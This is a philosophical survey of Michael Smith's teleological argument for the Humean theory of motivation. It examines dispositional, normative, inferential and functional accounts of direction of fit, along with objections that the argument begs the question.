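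Smith could hardly have avoided the idea of belief, since on his account what a desire disposes someone to do depends on her beliefs about how to get what she wants. Sobel and Copp mention that Lloyd Humberstone did not read Smith as analysing belief. If Smith was trying to explain only desire, he could use the idea of belief without circularity, provided he could explain belief in some other way.

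### Wanting what one cannot bring about

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that desires are dispositions to act. The simplest version implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, because she is disposed to do it. Smith's version avoids this, because it counts her as wanting to stutter only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will make her stutter, and she is not. Yet people seem able to want things that action is ill suited to bring about. Someone might want pi to be a rational number, want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does.

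A Humean could call these wishes and deny that they are desires. But anyone who uses "desire" in the broad sense, which includes wishes, can't easily say this. It is also doubtful that a wish is a different kind of state from a desire. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, discusses Alfred Mele's proposal that someone who is convinced she can't do a thing may wish she could, but doesn't desire to do it. Swartzer imagines Marty, who wishes he could travel back in time but is convinced that time travel is impossible. Marty then learns that Doc Brown thinks he has built a working time machine, and begins to think there is a small chance. Either this slight change of opinion has given Marty a new desire, or he had the desire all along.

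It is much more natural to say that the desire was there all along, which helps the dispositional theory. Marty could have been disposed to do whatever he believed would take him back in time, even while he believed that nothing would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply to the other cases, that the dispositions exist but reasonable people are unlikely to act on them. The committee case is the hardest. The person wants the decision not to depend on what she does, so it is difficult to say what she could be disposed to do about it.

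### Desire without motivation in depression

Swartzer also quotes people who have been severely depressed. Caitlin Davies said in a television series that she wanted to go outside and be with her friends, but "It doesn't matter how much you want to, you can't." Russell Goddard had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it so that he would be ready for his son's wedding. When the day came he couldn't get out of bed, which he said broke his heart. Swartzer finds it natural to think that depression left their desires intact but took away their motivation. If so, a person can want to do something without being motivated to do it.

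Swartzer is arguing against Humeans who also hold that moral judgments don't motivate by themselves, and who support this with examples of depression. In one of Mele's examples, Eve has unexpectedly lost her husband and children. She still judges that she ought to look after her sick uncle, but she feels no motivation to do it. Swartzer argues that if this shows that her judgment could never be a source of motivation, then Russell's case shows the same about desires.

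One Humean response is that Russell didn't want to go. Swartzer objects that we would then also have to deny that Russell cared about his son's happiness, since caring about it would normally motivate a father to go. A better response is that Russell was motivated, but so weakly that he thought he wasn't motivated at all. Swartzer concedes that, because of this possibility, his cases are not decisive. But a Humean who says this about Russell must let opponents say the same about Eve, whose moral judgment might also be motivating her too weakly for her to notice.

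The appeal to unnoticed motivation may also make the teleological argument unfalsifiable. If a depressed woman reports a desire but no motivation, the Humean answers that she has some motivation she can't detect. If a man reports that he acted from duty without any desire, the Humean answers that he had a desire he wasn't aware of. If people can be wrong about both their desires and the strength of their motivation, nothing they report can count against the argument. This weakens the argument, but not necessarily the Humean theory, which might have other support.

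The charge is somewhat too strong, because people's reports are not the only evidence of their motivation. If Caitlin was weakly motivated to see her friends, making it easier, for example by having them come to her house, should sometimes have led her to join them. A Humean's claim is testable if he specifies in advance what would count against weak motivation, but if he refuses, he is only telling us how he uses the word "desire".

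Smith has another reply, which does not depend on weak motivation. He defines desires as dispositions, and people can have a disposition that isn't affecting them at the moment. Someone who is asleep or under the influence of a drug can still want things. Depression might likewise block Russell's disposition to go to the wedding without destroying it.

Depression might also work by changing what people believe they can do. Swartzer mentions experiments in which dogs learned that they could not escape electric shocks and later stopped trying, even when escape might have been possible. Some psychologists have used this as a model of depression. If Russell had become convinced that nothing would get him to the wedding, he could still have been disposed to do whatever he believed would get him there, and yet have done nothing.

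It is hard to tell whether depression has blocked a disposition or removed it. Smithies acknowledges that the difference is hard to explain in more basic terms for any disposition. Russell's heartbreak suggests that he still wanted to be at the wedding, but it is direct evidence only of how he felt.

### Desires as dispositions to feel

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss hold that to have a basic desire for something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, attracted to the prospect of it or averse to the prospect of its absence. A desire is basic if the person does not have it because of any other desire or belief. Someone might want to drink cod liver oil only because she believes it will relieve her joint pain, but her desire to avoid the pain can be basic. Smithies and Weiss agree with Smith that a desire can persist while the person feels nothing,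 because a disposition to feel can persist without the feeling.

Smithies and Weiss's main example, from the philosopher Warren Quinn, is a man who switches on radios. He acts intentionally, and he'll enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they will explode. He feels no attraction to switching them on, and he doesn't do it to hear anything. He still satisfies Smith's definition, because his state endures when he sees that a radio is off and disposes him to turn it on. Smithies and Weiss argue that he has no reason to turn it on, since nothing he could find on reflection would count in favour of doing so. Because they also hold that basic desires always provide some reason to act, they conclude that he has no desire to turn on radios.

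Conversely, Smithies and Weiss argue that desire can exist without motivation. They adapt David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to stop it. In their version, his motivations are reversed, so he pursues pain even though it feels awful to him. They think he has good reason to avoid the pain and wants to avoid it, whatever he is disposed to do.

The madman is a bigger problem for Smith's definition of desire than for the teleological argument. The argument requires that everyone who has a goal has a desire, but not that every desire gives someone a goal. The same is true of Caitlin and Russell. The man with the radios is a bigger problem for the argument, because he appears to have a goal without a desire.

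A Humean can answer that he has a desire in the broad sense. Smithies and Weiss themselves recognise a wider class of motivational states that combine with representations to produce behaviour, and the teleological argument could be about those. Their premise that basic desires always provide reasons is also controversial, and Smithies names T. M. Scanlon, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit among those who dispute it. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, doubts that the way these experiences feel explains their rational significance, and emphasises their function instead. If Shaw is right, we may be able to explain the importance of feelings by what they do, though they may do more than prompt action.

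Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures, rooted to the ground, who care a great deal about the weather but have no disposition to behave in any way. They are a harder case for Smith than anyone with depression, because they never had a disposition to act that could be blocked. Smithies, who now analyses desire as a disposition to feel pleasure in what one imagines, thinks they can still want sunshine. Smithies classes Smith's theory as one in which desires can essentially involve feelings as well as motivation. In 2024 Smith described both affective and motivational dispositions as constitutive of intrinsic desire. On that view, the Weather Watchers have part of what makes up a desire for sunshine, which is easier to accept than that they have nothing like one.

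### The version that survives

The definition still works as an account of having a goal. To have *p* as a goal is to be in a state that normally persists when one comes to believe that not *p*, and that disposes one, unless something interferes, to do what one believes will bring *p* about. Because this account uses the idea of belief, it needs a separate explanation of belief, which must mention several roles. A person normally gives up a belief when she accepts something as good evidence against it, and she relies on her beliefs in reasoning and in choosing means to her goals. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, claims that many philosophers conflate affective desires with goal states, and that the two are quite distinct. If so, we should expect a definition suited to goals to fit some desires badly.

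The revised account keeps the most persuasive part of Smith's idea, that a belief and a goal respond differently to the same discovery. But it no longer distinguishes all beliefs from all desires by a single contrast. Smith's third premise, which counts every state that the world must fit as a desire, is also defensible as it stands only if "desire" is used in the broad sense, in which the man in Quinn's example wants the radios on. If "desire" is used in the ordinary sense, Smith would also have to show that everyone with a goal has a desire.

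## Can it be defined by norms, functions or rules of inference?

Many of the counterexamples to Smith's definition are states of mind that have gone wrong. Fred ought to become less sure that the day will be dry when he sees the black clouds, but he has no tendency to. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, gives a case involving desire. The economist Amartya Sen reported that women in India typically rated their health as better than men rated theirs, although the women were no healthier. Sen thought this was because the women knew they were less likely to get health care, and Law takes this to mean that they had stopped wanting it. On Smith's definition, their desire should have endured.

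A normative account can handle both cases, because it defines beliefs and desires by what ought to happen, and people don't always do what they ought. But the driver who sees a mirage is still a problem for this account, since she ought to go on believing the road is dry. Law concludes from similar illusions that beliefs ought to give way only to contrary perceptions that are accurate, or that we have no independent reason to doubt. He regards this as just the familiar advice to proportion our beliefs to the evidence.

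### Humberstone's background intentions

Lloyd Humberstone's 1992 account does without perceptions. He explains direction of fit by what a person intends about her own states of mind. Frost sets out his two formulas, in which B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not" and the stroke for "given that":

- Belief: Intend (¬B*p* / ¬*p*)
- Desire: Intend (*p* / W*p*)

A woman who believes that there is milk in the fridge intends not to believe it, given that there is none. If she wants there to be milk in the fridge, she intends there to be some, given that she wants it. Fred and the driver are no longer counterexamples. Fred may well intend not to believe that it will stay dry if it is going to rain, but he is sure that it won't rain.

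The order within each formula matters. "If there is no milk, I don't believe there is" is logically equivalent to "if I believe there is milk, there is". Someone who intended only that this conditional be true could succeed by buying milk whenever she believed there was some. The stroke must therefore mean that the person treats what comes after it as fixed and adjusts what comes before it, which is a clear statement of what "direction" might mean.

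People do not intend to satisfy all their desires. A man horrified by his desire to hurt someone does not intend to hurt anyone, even given that he wants to. Humberstone saw the problem and replied that "intend" was too committed a word, but according to Frost he never supplied a better one. He could not use "desire" or "value" instead, because someone might want to hold a comforting false belief, or think it good to hold one, and the belief would still be mistaken.

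The definition is also circular, because an intention is itself a state that the world must fit. Humberstone acknowledged this too, and defended himself against one version of the complaint. If we take intention as basic and use it to explain belief and desire, then an intention presumably has its direction of fit without a further intention behind it, and it is hard to see why a desire should need one. The account also requires too much of simple agents. Smith's hungry cat wants food but is unlikely to have intentions about its own beliefs and desires.

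### Zangwill and Gregory on reasons

Nick Zangwill's 1998 definition distinguishes beliefs by what would make them rational and desires by what they would make rational. As Sobel and Copp quote it, a state is a belief that *p* only if "the perceptual experience that p" would rationalise it. A state is a desire that *p* only if it would, by itself, rationalise the intention to bring it about that *p*. Seeing milk in the fridge makes it rational to believe there is milk there, and wanting milk there makes it rational to intend to get some.

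Sobel and Copp object that Zangwill, like Smith, needs an impossible kind of experience, one that is not a belief but affects beliefs as if it were. This objection seems less damaging to Zangwill than to Smith. The driver has no tendency to believe that the road is wet, but she could agree that its looking wet is some reason to believe it, though one outweighed by her knowledge of mirages. Zangwill has more trouble with beliefs that no perceptual experience could support directly, such as the belief that it will rain next month. If he allows that other kinds of evidence can make such beliefs rational, Sobel and Copp will reply that treating something as evidence already involves a belief. As for desires, it is doubtful that wanting never to have been born makes it rational to intend to bring that about.

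Gregory thinks that Humberstone's analysis fails in much the same way as Smith's, and defines direction of fit in terms of reasons instead. On this account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change when they don't match the world, while desires give us reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, which Gregory calls "unashamedly normative". It says that a state is a desire that *p* if, when *p* is not the case, the state gives the person a subjective reason to make *p* the case.

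Subjective reasons depend on how things are from the person's point of view, whereas objective reasons depend on the facts, whether or not she knows them. If the shop has closed down, a woman who wants milk has no objective reason to walk there, but she has a subjective reason as long as she believes it is open. The reason to give up a false belief has to be objective. If her flatmate has finished the milk without telling her, in one sense she should stop believing there is some, although nothing available to her supports doing so. The lack of milk is enough to give her this reason, so Gregory needs no perception or other introduced state in his account of belief, which is his main advantage over Smith and Zangwill.

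The definition relies on the controversial claim that having a desire gives someone a reason to act. Frost objects that merely having the desire is not enough. Treating the reason as subjective helps with cases where someone is mistaken about a shop, but not obviously with a desire to murder out of curiosity. A defender could reply that even this desire makes some actions sensible from the murderer's point of view, and that this need not count at all in favour of those actions. This is a weak sense of "reason", but it may be enough for the definition.

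Frost also thinks that any such definition is circular. If we already understand how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, we don't need direction of fit to explain the difference, and if we don't, the word "reason" will not help. But explaining states of mind by reasons can still be informative, even if we can't explain reasons further. Paar finds this useful in the theory of value, where some philosophers think that to be good is to be a fitting object of desire. Paar argues that Gregory's definition improves versions of this view that take reasons as basic. According to Law, however, Smith avoids normative terms because he wants to use belief and desire to analyse normative judgment, so Gregory's definition would be circular for him.

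### Do norms come too late?

Sobel and Copp have two general objections to normative accounts. The first applies to accounts on which the norm relates a state of mind directly to the world. For example, someone ought to believe *p* only if *p*, but may properly desire *p* even if not *p*. They think this presupposes that beliefs can be true, whereas desires can only be satisfied. Zangwill himself remarked that it "just raises the problem of how to distinguish between truth and satisfaction". The same milk in the fridge makes the belief that there is milk true and satisfies the desire for there to be milk, so saying that only the belief is true doesn't explain the difference.

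Gregory's definition mentions the fridge, the state of mind and a reason to change one or the other, but not truth. The absence of milk may give the woman reason to drop her belief only because it makes the belief false, but that is a question about what explains the norm.

Sobel and Copp's second objection is to defining direction of fit by norms. They hold that a state is subject to certain norms because it is a belief, not the other way around. They compare this to murder. All murders may be wrong, at least other things being equal, but some non-moral difference between murders and other killings must make them wrong. Likewise, if beliefs ought to track the world and desires need not, there must be some non-normative difference between them. Perhaps to believe something is to take it to be true.

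Norms do define some things. A chess piece is a bishop because of the rules about how players may move it, whatever its shape. But people didn't create the norms of belief by agreement, as they did the rules of chess. Papineau (1999) denies that any norms are peculiar to judgment, and derives the norms of judgment from moral or personal values. On his view, we should try to believe truths because of other things that matter to us, so the norm could hardly be what makes a state a belief. Frost takes the opposite view, that standards of correctness are built into the capacity to know. The second objection is therefore not decisive, but the normative theorist must explain why belief is more like a bishop than like a murder.

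### Archer's rules of inference

The accounts so far all define direction of fit by what happens, or should happen, when a state of mind and the world don't match. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, thinks that it can't be defined this way. Someone who assumes for the sake of argument that the fridge is full, or fantasises that it is, need not stop when she learns that it is empty. Yet the philosopher David Velleman, whom Archer quotes, classes assuming and fantasising with belief, because in each case the person represents something as being so, not as something to bring about. Archer concludes that when we should revise a state depends on its aim, and that belief and fantasy have the same direction of fit even though only belief aims at truth.

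Archer's own definition starts with speech. "The office door is shut" and "Shut the office door!" are both about the door's being shut. Given that Professor Smith is away if the office door is shut, it follows from the statement, but not from the command, that Professor Smith is away. Archer extends the contrast to states of mind. A woman who believes that she can make tea if there is milk in the fridge can infer that she can make tea from the belief that there is milk there, but not from the desire that there be milk there.

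A state has the direction of fit of belief if its content, combined with the way the person holds it, yields something true or false. It can then be part of an inference that is valid in the usual sense, where the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. Fantasies meet this condition, since a fan pretending to be Harry Potter can infer, within the pretence, that Voldemort killed his parents. Desires are like commands, which may have inferences of their own. For example, "fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism" and "do not acquiesce" seem to lead to "fight for freedom". But in these inferences, the satisfaction of the premises guarantees the satisfaction of the conclusion.

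This way of grouping states of mind is attractive, but it brings back the problem of truth and satisfaction. Archer grants, for the sake of argument, that a belief and a desire can have the same proposition as their content. Believing it must then yield a result that is true or false, while desiring it does not, and this is the difference we wanted to understand. Archer could answer that people use their beliefs as premises in reasoning but generally don't use their desires as premises, except in wishful thinking. Inference would then be one of the several roles that Sobel and Copp recommend as a better basis for distinguishing belief from desire.

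### Aims and biological functions

If beliefs have aims, we need to know what it means for a state of mind to aim at something. Frost finds a causal answer in Velleman's work. When all goes well, the facts cause the beliefs that represent them, whereas a choice causes what it represents. Milk in the fridge causes a woman to believe it is there, and her choice to buy milk causes some to be there. But a person's belief that she is a failure may help to make her one, and tomorrow's rain cannot cause anyone to expect it today. Velleman's more careful view is that mental mechanisms regulate our beliefs so that they track the truth. This view covers forecasts, since a sensible person revises her forecast when the sky clears.

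The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains aims by evolutionary history. The function of the heart is to pump blood, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. On this approach, the function of belief-forming mechanisms is to produce states that match the world, because such states helped our ancestors act successfully. The function of a desire for milk is to get the person to obtain milk. Functions also allow for failure in a way that tendencies do not. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is their function, and Fred's belief can likewise come from a mechanism whose function is to respond to clouds.

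Frost objects that a false belief might greatly help a person survive and that satisfying a desire might do the opposite. This shows that "ought to match the world" does not mean "would help the person survive by matching it", but Millikan's kind of theory doesn't claim that it does. A function depends on why a mechanism exists, and a mechanism that exists because it usually produced true beliefs may sometimes produce a useful false one. It is harder to say what a particular desire is for. Natural selection can't have favoured wanting a Picasso, so the function of that desire must somehow derive from a more general mechanism. That mechanism's function might be to promote reproduction, which may have little to do with getting people what they want.

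### Is there one relation with two directions?

In a 2014 article, Frost argues that all these attempts fail for the same reason. Talk of two directions suggests a single fitting relation in which mind and world can swap places, as in "the mind ought to fit the world" and "the world ought to fit the mind". This would explain why there are exactly two directions, because two things can come in only two orders. Frost requires a theory of direction of fit to identify one such relation, show that it is strictly symmetrical, and use it to explain the nature of the states that have a direction of fit. He concludes that no theory does all three.

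It is difficult to find a norm that applies in the same sense to both beliefs and desires. It can't be a moral norm, since some desires are wicked. Nor can it be a norm of reasons or rationality, since these come in practical and theoretical kinds that themselves need explaining. That leaves Frost with correctness, and it is unclear whether this is a norm at all. In an example he takes from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, there is a correct way to play Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata, but this doesn't settle whether a pianist ought to play it that way, since he might hit wrong notes to amuse his friends.

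Even if correctness is a norm, it applies to every belief but not to every desire, because some desires never lead to action. When Anscombe's shopper wants shark tackle in a town that sells none, he never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be incorrect. Beliefs can also be about anything, whereas the states that lead to action seem to be about what the person herself is going to do. A theorist could restore the symmetry by allowing such a state to be about 2 + 2 being 4, but it would then lose the connection with action that made it interesting.

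These arguments are convincing against the idea that direction of fit is one relation pointing two ways, but they don't refute Smith, who needs only some feature that goals have and beliefs lack. As Frost points out, Smith says in a footnote that talk of direction of fit is often too "slack" and that we would do better to speak directly of patterns of dispositions. Smith's definition was already asymmetric, since it gives desires two dispositions and beliefs only one.

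Sergio Tenenbaum, a philosopher of practical reason, suspects that Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective appeals to more than one intuition. He thinks direction of fit is best understood through the different ideals that guide us when we move from provisional attitudes to settled ones. We move from how things seem to what we believe, guided by truth, and we make a corresponding move when we decide what to do. He argues that we cannot state this difference without circularity, although it tells us something about the two kinds of enquiry.

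Tenenbaum also thinks that Anscombe's example illustrates a difference in inference. The shopper has to get from a general description, "butter", to a particular packet, and the detective has to do the reverse. They can therefore make different mistakes in inference, whatever we think about belief and desire. If this is right, the example supports the Humean distinction much less than philosophers have supposed. *In a Fitter Direction* recommends giving up the metaphor, which seems reasonable for the purpose of defining belief and desire. But even without the metaphor, we can still ask whether having a goal requires a state that is not a belief.

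### Putting the definitions into Smith's argument

Smith's second premise is that having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit, and his third is that being in such a state is desiring. A new definition of "must fit" has to make both premises true.

On Gregory's definition the third premise is automatically true, so the argument depends on the second, which means that anyone with a goal is in a state that gives her a subjective reason to achieve it. Quinn's man with the radios is a possible counterexample, since he has the goal of turning them on but, according to Smithies and Weiss, no reason to. A moral example is more important. If a woman believes that she ought to visit a sick friend, this belief gives her a subjective reason to visit him if anything does. Gregory's definition prevents the belief from counting as a desire to visit him only if we insist that the two differ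 in content, because the belief is that she ought to go and the desire is that she goes. But then Smith needs to show that she has a second state with the right content, and the claim about reasons does not show that. In later work Gregory identifies desires with beliefs of this sort, and *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* treats direction of fit as a contrast between two roles that a single state could play.

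Archer's definition makes the second premise plausible, because people naturally express a goal as an instruction to themselves. But a wish for sunshine also has the form of a command, and it may not lead anyone to act. Since Archer's test concerns which inferences are valid, a rationalist can accept it and still hold that a belief sometimes motivates people without any command-like state.

The biological account suits Smith best. If the function of a desire for milk is to get someone to obtain milk, then the desire moves her when it works properly. But the account allows a single state to have the functions of both belief and desire, and Millikan thinks some simple representations have both.

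A deeper problem with the normative definitions is that what ought to happen does not by itself determine what can motivate anyone. People ought to keep their promises, but it doesn't follow that a promise can make someone act without a desire, or that it can't. Law argues that direction of fit, read normatively, is therefore irrelevant to the Humean theory. In his example, someone offers to make you rich if you can bring yourself to believe that there is a procession of pixies on a nearby wall. If you manage it, you have a reason to give up the belief, because the evidence is against it, and a reason to keep it, because of the money. These are different kinds of reason, so one state can be subject to both without contradiction. Law thinks one state could likewise be subject to the norms of both belief and desire.

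*Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* argues, against views that give moral beliefs both directions of fit, that only an attitude's "dominant" direction is responsible for its character and function. But if the directions are norms, this reply needs an account of what makes one norm dominant and why that norm should determine what the state can cause.

A Humean might try to connect norms with motivation through rationality. Rational people tend to do what they have subjective reason to do, so if desires provide such reasons, we should expect desires to move them. This is plausible, but an opponent can use the same principle to argue about beliefs. If the woman's belief that she ought to visit her friend gives her a subjective reason to go, and she is rational, we should expect the belief to move her too.

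## Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

A teacher has promised to return her students' papers tomorrow. Friends on their way to a party stop by as she starts marking, but she stays behind, telling them that she is doing what she has to do and not what she wants to do. Sinhababu (2009) gives this example in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* and thinks that Humeans can explain it. Smith's argument implies that the teacher does want to mark the papers, because she has the goal of marking them and having a goal is a way of desiring. Many critics suspect that Smith can get this result only by assuming it, but they have different mistakes in mind, and some versions of the charge are much stronger than others.

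### Two senses of "desire", and a third

If "desire" means any state that moves someone to act, then the teacher has a desire to mark the papers simply because something in her mind moved her to do it. An opponent who thinks that her belief about her promise moved her can accept this and call the belief a desire. If "desire" instead means what people usually mean when they say they have no desire to do something, it is controversial that she has one, and Smith needs a further argument for his third premise, that being in a state the world must fit is desiring.

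Sinhababu notes that G. F. Schueler spends much of his book *Desire* (1995) on an objection of this sort, and that Stephen Darwall, T. M. Scanlon and John McDowell raise it too. They warn against accepting the Humean theory on the grounds that it is obviously true in the weak sense of "desire" and then treating it as established in the strong sense.

Michael Huemer gives a blunt version in his essay *Moral Motivation*. He lists four kinds of motive: appetites, emotions, prudence, and impartial reasons, which are reasons to do what one judges good or right overall. If we define "desire" to cover all four, it is trivial that intentional action always comes from desire. Huemer thinks the ordinary word covers only appetites and emotions, which would make the Humean theory obviously false. His reading of the word is too narrow, since people naturally say that they want to save for their old age.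 But people do tend to contrast the teacher's motive, which falls in the fourth group, with wanting.

*The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects that Humeans rely on a self-fulfilling hypothesis. If acting at all requires a desire, then the teacher counts as having had one even if she looks carefully and finds none. A Humean can answer that she has a desire she isn't aware of, but then he can't simply cite her action as evidence for his theory.

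Smith's switch to pro-attitudes doesn't stop the argument from assuming its conclusion if a pro-attitude is just whatever moves someone. Holton doubts that Smith means this, because Smith rejects states with both directions of fit as incoherent when he could have classed them as desires.

Smith's definition of direction of fit gives "desire" a sense between the other two. The teacher's state persists when she sees that the papers are unmarked, and it disposes her to do whatever she thinks will get them marked. For example, if the light in her office fails, she will take them home. She can be in this state without feeling any inclination to mark papers, but when we say she is in it, we are saying more than that something moved her.

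Smith can therefore escape the charge of triviality, but an anti-Humean can accept his remaining claim. She can agree that the teacher is in a state of this kind and add that the teacher is in it because she believes she ought to keep her promise. If the anti-Humean thinks such beliefs can themselves set goals, she can even say that the belief is that state.

Huemer also suggests why people find the Humean theory plausible before they hear any argument for it. Suppose someone at a railway station believes that the airport train is about to leave. This belief doesn't favour boarding unless we add that she wants to get to the airport. Most beliefs are like this, but the belief that it would be good to go to the airport already favours going. Huemer thinks that Humeans consider only beliefs like the one about the train and then generalise. He is right that examples like buying milk can't show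 that no belief motivates by itself. But a belief can favour an action without moving anyone to do it, since a person can believe that it would be good to go to the airport and still not go.

### Does "direction of fit" keep the same meaning?

In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, a reply to Philip Pettit, Smith (2004) says that the metaphor of direction of fit is an uncontroversial description of belief and desire. He then replaces the metaphor with his dispositional account and applies the result to goals.

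Few people dispute the metaphor, but the account that replaces it is controversial. Some critics therefore accuse Smith of equivocation, which is using a word in different senses at different steps. They think no single conception of direction of fit meets all three of his requirements: it must describe beliefs and desires in a way that his opponents accept, class goals with desires, and exclude beliefs from that class.

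A normative conception is the easiest to agree on, since nearly everyone accepts that a false belief is mistaken and that an unfulfilled desire need not be. But it explains little about how goals cause behavior. The teacher has made no mistake merely because her papers are still unmarked at eight o'clock, but we can't infer from this what kept her in the office. The dispositional conception is much better for goals, because it describes how she will behave until the papers are done. However, mirages and stubborn believers pose problems for it as a description of belief.

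Neither conception easily rules out a belief that also has a desire's direction of fit. The normative conception doesn't rule it out if, as Law argues, one state can be subject to the norms of both belief and desire. The dispositional conception doesn't rule it out either. The teacher would give up her belief that she ought to mark the papers if she learned that her students had released her from the promise, but she doesn't give it up when she sees that the papers are unmarked. So the belief could respond to evidence in the usual way and also dispose her to mark the papers, and the two dispositions would not conflict.

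Smith can avoid equivocating if he uses the dispositional conception throughout and applies it only to goals. But his conclusion is then that anyone who acts for a reason is in a state that sets a goal, which an anti-Humean could already accept. To answer the charge of equivocation this way, he has to give up the claim that beliefs can't set goals.

### Nagel's motivated desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel grants that there is a desire whenever someone acts, but denies that this shows what moved her. His argument concerns motivated desires, which, unlike hunger, people have for a reason. May's *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (2013) gives the example of wanting to take a painkiller because you believe it will relieve your headache.

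Humeans accept that some desires are motivated by other desires, as the desire for the painkiller is. Nagel claims that some are motivated by a judgment alone. If the teacher marks the papers intentionally because she promised to, it follows that she wants to mark them, in the broad sense of "want". But we attribute this desire to her only because of what she is doing and why. Whatever explains her marking the papers will explain the desire too. To understand why she stayed in, we can therefore disregard the desire and look at her earlier judgment that she ought to keep her promise.

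Nagel can accept Smith's weaker principle, that nobody has a motivating reason without a desire and a means-end belief, because the teacher has both. But he has to reject the stronger principle, that her reason consists of that desire and belief, because he thinks it consists of her judgment and that the desire accompanies it.

This objection finds a real weakness in the argument, and if any version of the charge of begging the question succeeds against the strong principle, this one does. In his reply to Pettit, Smith calls it a commonplace that an agent's motivating reason is "partially constituted by" a state that embodies her having a goal. But the commonplace is surely just that people who act for reasons have goals. Smith's claim goes further, because it makes the goal part of the reason and not just something that accompanies it. Nagel denies that further claim, so Smith can't treat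 it as agreed.

Nagel shows that we can't infer what a desire does from its presence, but he doesn't show that it does nothing. By definition, anyone with sunburn has been in the sun, yet the sun still caused the burn. Similarly, the teacher's acting intentionally might imply that she had a desire, and that desire might still be what moved her. If desires are states with effects, as Smith thinks, her judgment may have produced a desire that made her stay. Her judgment would then explain her action through the desire, and the strong principle would be true.

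For someone who thinks moral beliefs can move us, it may not matter much which of these is right. Either way, the teacher's judgment starts the process without needing an earlier desire. May reads Nagel as holding that beliefs produce desires, not that beliefs are desires.

### Desire out, desire in

In a 1990 article on practical reason, R. Jay Wallace returned to the question of where desires come from. He used the name "desire-out, desire-in" for the Humean principle that reasoning can end in a new desire only if some desire went into it. Sinhababu adds this condition to Smith's theory. In his answer to *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, Smith treats the origin of desires as a separate question, so he doesn't claim that the teleological argument settles it.

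May puts the question more exactly by distinguishing ultimate desires, which are for things in themselves, from instrumental ones, which are for things as means. Humeans hold that all ultimate desires are unmotivated. Rationalists hold that some are motivated. In the teacher's case, the explanations would run as follows:

- **Rationalist:** She believes that she ought to mark the papers. This belief makes her want to mark them, and so she does.
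- **Humean:** She already wants to do whatever she ought to do. She believes that she ought to mark the papers, so she comes to want to mark them, and she does.

In both explanations she has a desire to mark the papers when she starts marking, so we can't choose between them by arguing that there must be such a desire. May therefore accepts that acting intentionally requires a desire, and even that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. He also counts Smith among the rationalists, because Smith accepts that beliefs can produce desires.

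Some Humeans have tried to extend the argument to reach Wallace's question. James Lenman, whom May discusses, concedes that a belief might cause a desire without help from another desire, but denies that we could make sense of the resulting desire. Nagel had imagined someone who wants to put parsley on the moon on learning that there is none there. Unless she had some aversion to a moon without parsley, her desire is baffling. Lenman thinks that the teacher's desire would be equally baffling if her belief alone produced it.

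That is hard to accept. If she tells us that she believes she ought to keep her promise, we can see what she thought favoured spending the evening on marking, whereas someone who tells us only that the moon has no parsley gives us no idea what they saw in doing so. Lenman could insist that an action can make sense to a person only as a means to something she already wants, but this is a theory about what counts as a good reason, and Smith's premises contain nothing like it.

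Stephen Finlay extends the argument by claiming that a person who adopts an end voluntarily must do so out of some further desire. If a belief by itself brings about a new desire, he argues, she is passive, much as she is in a reflex. May replies that this begs the question, and it is at least doubtful that a further desire would make her less passive. When the teacher's desire to keep promises and her belief about the papers produce a desire to mark them, the new desire is still caused by other states of mind. A Humean will say that this differs from a reflex because it is rational to want the means to one's ends, but a rationalist can likewise say that it is rational to want to do what one believes one ought to do.

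May also argues that the Humean view leads to a regress. If nobody can acquire a desire without an earlier one, then the teacher's desire to do what she ought requires an earlier desire, which requires another, and so on without end. Humeans must therefore allow some desires to arise without help from other desires, and May sees no principled reason why a belief couldn't produce one of them. One possible reason is that these desires arise without reasoning, as hunger does and as the teacher's concern for promises perhaps did, through her upbringing. The Humean principle restricts only reasoning, so it isn't arbitrary in the way May suggests, though it is so far unsupported.

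Nagel compares the urge to put a desire behind every motive with the urge to put a belief behind every inference. Lewis Carroll's story "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows why the second urge is mistaken. Someone who accepts that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, can infer *q* without needing a further belief that such inferences are valid. If she needed that belief, she would need another to connect it with the rest, and so on without end. Likewise, the teacher might go from believing that she ought to mark the papers to wanting to mark them, without a further desire to do what she ought. The comparison shows that the rationalist's explanation is coherent, but not that people's minds work that way.

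### Who has to prove what?

May thinks Humeans have the burden of proof, because everyday explanations often cite only a belief. When Charlie Crist, then governor of Florida, proposed pardoning the singer Jim Morrison, he said he was doing it simply because he thought it was the right thing to do. When May searched the internet, phrases such as "because she thought it was the right thing to do" returned about 17.7 million results, and "because it was the right thing to do" another 17.8 million. Phrases such as "because he wanted to do the right thing" returned only 4.5 million. He argues that we should take what people say literally unless we have clear reasons not to.

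But these numbers show only what people bother to mention. If someone says that she went out because she thought the shop was open, we accept her explanation and still assume that she wanted something from the shop. A true explanation can leave out what everyone takes for granted, and most people take it for granted that others want to do the right thing. May acknowledges that Humeans can treat these explanations as incomplete, but replies that they must justify doing so. The shop example suggests that they need very little justification. His evidence does count against Humeans who claim that common sense supports their view.

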